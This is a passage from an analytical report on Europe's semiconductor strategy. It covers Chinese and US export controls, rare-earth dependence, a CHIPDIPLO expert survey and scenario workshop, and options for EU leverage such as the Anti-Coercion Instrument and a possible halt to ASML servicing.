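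China wants to rely less on American technology and has turned down much of what Trump offered, so the H200 decision was a smaller gain for Beijing than it first seemed. If Teer is right about why the ASML plan was withdrawn, its withdrawal was a much larger gain, because it kept Chinese factories running.

### What this means for Europe

Teer worries first about the unequal treatment that his workshop participants had warned about. The H20 and H200 decisions opened the Chinese market only to American sellers, while controls on European exports stayed in place. American firms have so far gained less than he expected because Beijing restricted the imports, but the legal imbalance remains, and the MATCH Act would widen it.

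He also worries that scarcity will divide the allies. China has forbidden European companies to re-export controlled materials to the United States. If Washington ran short of magnets for missiles, it could ask European governments to send some anyway, and they would have to choose between angering Trump and losing their own supply. The allies are also competing for the remaining supply. The United States is building a stockpile with a $10 billion government loan, and the Australian producer Lynas has promised Japanese industry 75% of its heavy rare earths. European governments have no stockpiles beyond a pilot project.

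Teer suspects that Beijing already favours American buyers. He cites a trader who said that selling a ton of terbium took three to four days in the United States and three to four weeks in Europe. American companies may also decide faster or pay more, so the difference is weak evidence that Chinese licensing favours them.

### Japan in early 2026

China has put harsher pressure on Japan than on Europe. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan's armed forces could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. On 6 January 2026, Beijing banned exports to Japan of any item on its dual-use list, which has more than 800 entries, if the item was meant for military users or for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's military. In January and February, China sent Japan no gallium, germanium, terbium or dysprosium.

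This also affects Europe. Japan makes only 4% of the world's permanent magnets, but Teer considers it Europe's most promising source outside China. Apart from China, only Japan and Europe make gallium arsenide wafers, and Japanese production could stop once stocks run out.

Teer sees the ban as a warning to any government that might support Taiwan. It shows that Beijing will single out one country and cut off some materials completely. It is hard to know whether the ban has made other governments more cautious, because a government that stays silent about Taiwan rarely explains why.

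Beijing could go further. Teer counts 11 more materials that China mostly produces but whose export it does not yet control, and the dual-use list includes chemicals and semiconductor wafers. But the Trivium analysts point out that restricting rare earths costs China unusually little. Chinese companies earn far more from batteries and other manufactured goods, so they would lose more if Beijing restricted those.

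### How European chip experts rate the threat

Teer and Sel invited 237 people from CHIPDIPLO's network to take part in their risk survey. The 55 who responded, between 16 April and 8 May 2026, mostly worked in the chip industry or in research. They scored each threat from 0 to 10 for the period until late 2031, once for chip supply and once for the competitiveness of Europe's chip industry. These are the results for six of the twenty threats:

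| Threat | Supply | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the Taiwan Strait | 8.20 | 6.05 |
| Export controls on materials | 7.96 | 7.02 |
| Export controls on chip technology and equipment | 7.47 | 7.31 |
| Export controls on legacy chips | 7.15 | 4.75 |
| Other countries' limits on EU exports | 6.02 | 6.16 |
| Lack of private capital in the EU | 6.35 | 7.96 |

The respondents ranked controls on materials as the second-greatest threat to supply, after a Taiwan conflict. The eleven policymakers rated this threat higher than the 27 industry representatives did, with averages of 9.00 and 7.33. The respondents considered Europe's shortage of private capital the greatest threat to competitiveness.

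The scores are hard to interpret precisely. Teer and Sel wanted respondents to combine how likely a threat was with how much damage it would do, but the instructions did not say so. A high score for Taiwan could mean that people expect a war or that they think one would be catastrophic. The 182 people who did not respond may have been less worried than those who did.

When the survey came out, Teer told Reuters that China still appeared to be the biggest threat, but that dependence on the United States seemed to have become "of much greater concern" under Trump's second administration (Sterling, in *Chinese and US risks mean EU chip sector faces a 'bleak future'*). The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe's chip sector facing a bleak future* (2026) reported that the United States was now almost as great a concern for Brussels as China.

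Teer may be right, but the survey cannot show whether concern about Washington is growing, because this was the first edition and there are no earlier scores to compare. The question about limits on EU exports covered American and Chinese rules together, and the one about chip technology and equipment did not name a country, although Europe depends heavily on the United States for both. Respondents did mention the unpredictability of the US administration when they listed risks that the survey had left out. To measure a change, a second edition would have to ask about the two governments separately, and a third would have to repeat the questions.

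## How does Teer think Europe can gain leverage over Beijing and Washington?

European governments want their chip policy to deliver both strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability, but they probably cannot afford both. Strategic autonomy is the ability to act, and to obtain essential chips, without relying on others. Governments pursue it by paying for chip factories and stockpiles at home. Strategic indispensability means holding technologies that others need, so that they have reason not to harm you. Pursuing it means spending the money instead on companies like ASML, research institutes such as imec in Belgium, and new fields such as photonic chips, which carry data with light.

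With its Chips Act of 2023, the EU set out to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, about double its share at the time. It is very unlikely to reach that target. The Commission's own research points to 11.7%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission's public consultation for the Chips Act*, and ASML's estimates imply that reaching 20% would take more than €250 billion. Teer favours "European indispensability and allied autonomy", in which Europe would specialise in what others need and rely on a group of allies for much of the rest. This combination had come first at a workshop he helped run.

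### Four futures for 2035

CHIPDIPLO held the workshop on 26 June 2025 with Brainport Development, the economic development agency of the region where ASML has its headquarters. Of the 50 participants, 32 came from chip companies, research organisations and regional development bodies. The others were mostly think tank researchers, with a few officials. The group discussed four scenarios for 2035 and the policies each would require.

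In the European Semiconductor Fortress scenario, Europe reproduces the whole supply chain. It makes 20% of the world's chips, including the most advanced AI chips, and no longer needs foreign chipmaking machines. But ASML loses its monopoly on EUV machines in 2034, when a Chinese competitor starts making them.

Fortified European Critical Sectors is more modest. Europe makes 10% of the world's chips and no AI chips. It can supply its hospitals, armed forces, power grids and telecoms networks for five years from stockpiles and some domestic production. ASML loses its monopoly here too.

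In the scenario "Allied Autonomy, European Indispensability", Europe makes only 6% of the world's chips. Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea move enough production of legacy chips and raw materials out of China to end their dependence on Beijing. ASML keeps its monopoly and Europe leads in photonics. In return for its cooperation, Washington demands that European research institutes exclude Chinese researchers.

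ASML also keeps its monopoly in the Continent of Choke Points, but Europe makes just 4% of the world's chips. China's share grows from 24% to 40%, and China still dominates raw materials.

Thirty-two participants scored each scenario from 1 to 10 in the final survey. The last two columns average their answers for four crises: a Chinese export embargo, an American one, a war over Taiwan and a war in Korea.

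| Scenario | Likely by 2035 | In the EU's interest | Protects Europe's supply | Lets the EU deter crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Semiconductor Fortress | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Fortified European Critical Sectors | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Allied Autonomy, European Indispensability | 7.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Continent of Choke Points | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Participants thought the Fortress would cost far too much. The EU would have to relax its limits on state aid, build many new power plants and draw engineers away from other industries. They expected this to produce "hollow champions" that could not compete abroad, while partners and rivals closed their markets in retaliation. They rated Fortified Critical Sectors only slightly higher. Chips in a five-year stockpile go out of date, and hospitals and armies could be left with them.

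Allied Autonomy appealed to them because Europe could keep investing in its strengths, and the allies would offer a large market to make up for lost sales in China. The Continent of Choke Points would be cheap but leave Europe dependent on China for materials and legacy chips.

The organisers wrote the scenarios in a way that favoured this result. ASML loses its monopoly in both self-sufficient futures, so participants could not score one in which Europe made more of its own chips and ASML stayed ahead. Yet a Europe with more chip factories would not necessarily fall behind in lithography. Allied Autonomy also assumes that the allies end their dependence on China. Teer and his co-authors admit in the CHIPDIPLO paper that participants may have underestimated how hard this is, and that Europe and its partners are "not even remotely on track".

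### The case for guaranteed supply

The Fortress scored highest for protecting supply. Its advantage over Allied Autonomy is small in a Chinese embargo (5.6 against 5.3) but larger in an American one (5.5 against 4.5) or a war in Korea (5.3 against 4.1). Relying on allies works less well when they are unwilling or unable to deliver.

The workshop also did not include the people with the most to gain from guaranteed supply. The paper concedes that arms manufacturers, hospitals, energy companies and carmakers might have cared more about autonomy. Even some chip industry participants wanted autonomy for their own inputs, and called for stockpiles of raw materials that would last several years.

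AI chips are the hardest case. In March 2025, 54 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to pursue indispensability, but also wanted Europe to design and produce its own AI chips. They argued that Europe, which relies on American designs and Taiwanese factories, "cannot take continued access to advanced technologies for granted". The Commission has moved in their direction by adding AI chips and leading-edge production to the priorities in its 2026 proposal for a second Chips Act, according to the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's association.

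*Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, argues that making leading-edge chips in the EU is unrealistic for now. The factories need a dense network of suppliers and experienced engineers, who are scarce, and Taiwan and South Korea have little reason to share either. European demand comes mainly from carmakers and industrial firms, which don't need the newest chips. In July 2025, Intel cancelled a planned factory in Magdeburg, partly because too few customers had committed to buying from it.

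A factory in Europe does not guarantee supply either. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips in Hamburg and sends many of them to Dongguan in China for cutting and packaging. When the Dutch government froze the company's assets in autumn 2025, Beijing blocked the finished chips from returning to Europe. Carmakers panicked, and the government suspended its intervention.

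Bruegel expects indispensability to give Europe leverage in three ways. Other powers need Europe's cooperation to carry out their own plans, Europe can retaliate if they cut it off, and they have a commercial interest in keeping it supplied. As an example of the first, Bruegel says American controls on lithography work only if the Dutch take part. The MATCH Act is an attempt to change that. If Washington can stop ASML's sales by restricting American components, it needs Dutch consent much less.

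The Centre for Future Generations also argues for indispensability but suggests a compromise on AI chips. It would leave the chips that train large models to Nvidia and help European firms design chips that run finished models inside cars, machines and other devices. Low energy use and reliability matter more in these devices, and European companies are already good at both. This would not give Europe the training chips that the MEPs worry about losing, but it would cost far less than making everything.

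### Making production outside China pay

Teer's proposals begin with raw materials, where Europe has the least leverage. He wants the G7, Australia, South Korea and other willing countries to finance new mines and refineries through loans, equity stakes and other state support, and to agree on a joint price floor. If they guaranteed producers $500 a kilogram for a metal and cheap Chinese exports pushed the market price down to $300, they would pay producers the $200 difference. China could then no longer bankrupt a new refinery by flooding the market.

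He compares two estimates from the International Energy Agency. Building enough rare-earth production outside China, from mine to magnet, to meet the rest of the world's demand would take another $60 billion of public and private investment. A complete Chinese cut-off would cost Europe $1.5 trillion a year. If the investment prevented all of that loss, a 4% chance of a single year-long cut-off would be enough to justify it. But the $60 billion excludes the running cost of a price floor and all materials other than rare earths.

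Teer suggests that Europe restart gallium refining, which Germany and Hungary still did in the mid-2010s, and expand germanium production in Belgium. For rare earth ore, he would have Europe rely on existing mines in Australia and California, because new European mines might not open until the 2030s, if at all.

Once the new suppliers are running, Teer would shift the cost from taxpayers to buyers. Governments would put tariffs on Chinese materials and components, and public buyers would have to choose products with "Europe and partner" content. Companies would then have a reason to buy from the new refineries even if Chinese metal was cheaper, and governments could phase out the price floor. If this worked, the allies would do the same for legacy chips, wafers and chemicals before China came to dominate them too. He prefers this to permanent subsidies, which he fears would lead to the "Sovietisation"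 of European industry.

Bruegel is wary of such purchasing rules because they distort markets, create paperwork and may achieve little in chips, since governments buy so few of them. Teer's tariffs would also reach private buyers, but they would raise costs for carmakers and wind turbine manufacturers that already struggle against Chinese rivals. He accepts that these companies are right to worry, and would protect them with further tariffs on finished Chinese goods. A plan to produce more gallium and rare earths would therefore grow into a much broader trade conflict, and European consumers would bear part of the cost.

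### Deterring Beijing in the meantime

According to EUISS, Teer has warned that Europe is "nowhere close" to ending its dependence on China within the next decade. Until then, he wants Europe to threaten something Beijing values to deter it from cutting supplies.

His first tool is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU respond to economic pressure from another state with trade and investment countermeasures. Member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion is taking place, so no single government can veto the finding. The EU had not yet used the law by February, according to Houthoff's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2026), a law firm's guide. Teer would use it to restrict China's access to the European market, which matters more to Beijing while Chinese domestic demand is weak.

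In *Tech War 2.0*, Teer called for activating the instrument against Beijing without naming a trigger. In his later study, he calls for activating it if China's measures against Japan harm European interests or if China brings its October 2025 rare earth rules into force. The suspension of those rules ends in January, so Europe may soon have to decide whether to activate it.

Other analysts agree that Europe's market gives it leverage but doubt that Europe is ready to use it. Corlin (2026) wrote for Euronews that another EUISS report recommended making the instrument easier to deploy. In a paper for the Berlin think tank GPPi, Tim Rühlig writes that Beijing does not currently think it has much to lose in Europe. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, points out that the EU still lacks clear guidelines for applying countermeasures, so Beijing has little idea what consequences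 it would face for a given act of coercion.

Teer's second tool is export controls, above all on chip technology. ASML is the obvious source of pressure, and one study he cites found no other clear European chokepoint. A second found more, and a third counted 43 products for which China depends heavily on the EU. Teer suspects Europe has more leverage than such studies show, because most of them do not use detailed company information. He proposes a new EU office, modelled on the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, that would host company experts and map who depends on whom.

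### If Europe threatened to stop servicing Chinese machines

Teer does not work through a particular threat, but a halt to servicing is a natural one to test. Suppose China brings its October rules into force in January, and the Dutch government, with EU backing, then announces that ASML will stop servicing immersion DUV machines in Chinese-owned factories unless Beijing withdraws the rules.

The Netherlands could probably do this with its existing licensing powers. The Biden administration was already pressing it to stop some servicing in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). That August, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, relayed reports that the Dutch government would let some licences for maintenance and spare parts expire.

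Chinese factories could keep running their machines until parts wore out or needed recalibrating, and longer if they had spare parts in stock. Output would then fall for many kinds of chips, from processors to the simple chips in cars. European companies that buy Chinese legacy chips would also run short. The damage would last only until Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines themselves, so Europe could carry out this threat only once, and every year of Chinese progress weakens it.

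ASML would lose money. China provided 33% of its sales in 2025, according to Bruegel, and about 20% this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the American bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. A servicing ban alone would cost less at first, but Chinese factories would be unlikely to order new machines from a supplier that might stop servicing them. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a solidarity fund for companies hurt by export controls, so that one firm and one country would not bear the whole cost.

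China would probably respond by cutting raw material exports further. ASML might cope, since its finance chief said in October 2025 that it had enough rare earths in stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. Carmakers, which need magnets, are more exposed, so Europe could suffer before China did. Teer says China has a high tolerance for economic pain. He concedes that retaliation carries risks, but argues that Europe would lose far more if China kept using its materials as a weapon and European industry kept shrinking.

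Washington would probably be divided. The sponsors of the MATCH Act want this ban, while the White House is negotiating a longer trade deal with Beijing and might not welcome a new dispute. Teer thinks such bills in Congress could help end the truce between Trump and Xi and open the way for joint countermeasures.

The MATCH Act might hurt Chinese chipmakers more than anything Europe would do alone, but if it became law, Europe could no longer trade servicing for rare earths. Europe's threat to stop servicing works only if Europe can also offer to resume it once China backs down, and the act would forbid that.

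The Dutch campaign against the bill also makes the threat less believable. People's Daily Online reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and criticised it as unilateral. Members of the Dutch parliament told Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it aims to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten objects partly to Washington deciding alone, so his government could still impose its own ban. But the parliament members' argument would also apply to a Dutch ban, and Beijing could quote it.

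### Would the threats work?

Participants at the June workshop expected Europe's indispensability to deter other powers very little. Even under Allied Autonomy, they gave the EU 4.5 out of 10 for deterring a Chinese embargo and 3.2 for deterring a war over Taiwan. For deterring an American embargo, they rated the Fortress, in which ASML has lost its monopoly, slightly higher than the Continent of Choke Points, at 4.2 to 4.0. If control of key technologies were the main deterrent, the Continent of Choke Points should have scored clearly higher.

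According to EUISS, the Financial Times cited the paper for its argument that chokepoints would strengthen deterrence. EUISS presents this as the paper's conclusion, but in the paper it is the theory that the workshop then tested.

Teer argues that being indispensable gives Europe leverage only if it can credibly threaten to withhold its technology and close its market. The low scores may therefore reflect doubts about Europe's willingness to act, which is plausible, although the survey did not ask about it. Some participants made a similar point when they called for an EU mechanism to turn chokepoints into usable threats. Such a mechanism would require member states to give up some control over export licences. Bruegel suggests a milder version in which they keep the final decision but share information and consult one another, and the Commission gives its opinion.

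In January 2026, the Trump administration threatened an extra 10% tariff on European countries that opposed its plans to take control of Greenland. It backed down after the EU threatened €93 billion in trade countermeasures. This gives Teer a counterexample to the view of participants at his earlier workshop, in April 2025, who doubted that threats would move Washington. He concludes that the United States tolerates much less economic pain than China, because its companies depend on European business and it holds national elections every two years. The June participants also thought Washington somewhat easier to deter than Beijing.

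The Greenland episode is encouraging for Europe, but it is one case, and Trump may have had other reasons to retreat. The EU also threatened American exports in general and did not threaten to withhold chip technology, so the episode doesn't resolve the April participants' doubts about withholding that technology from a country that helps defend Europe.

Europe's chip companies also need their Chinese customers. Participants at both workshops answered that Beijing is closing this market anyway and that the allies can offer another. But the allied market does not exist yet, so a company that gave up its Chinese sales now would have to wait for the replacement. The United States has also put a 15% tariff on many European goods, including chips.

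The allies also compete for the same materials, and Teer expects the competition to get worse in a crisis. He wants Europe to invest in American and Japanese projects so that it has a say in who gets the output, and to ask for access to the American stockpile. Other things being equal, he would rather Europe partner with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain or Australia than with the United States.

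Europe would be a junior investor. The EU plans to make €3 billion available in 2026, while Washington claims to have mobilised $30 billion in loans, investments and other support between July 2025 and February 2026. The American figure includes letters of interest, so the real gap may be smaller. Europe has more to offer as a customer, because it needs large amounts of these materials for its wind turbines, electric cars and rearmament. New refineries need buyers who will commit for years, but European companies have so far been reluctant to.
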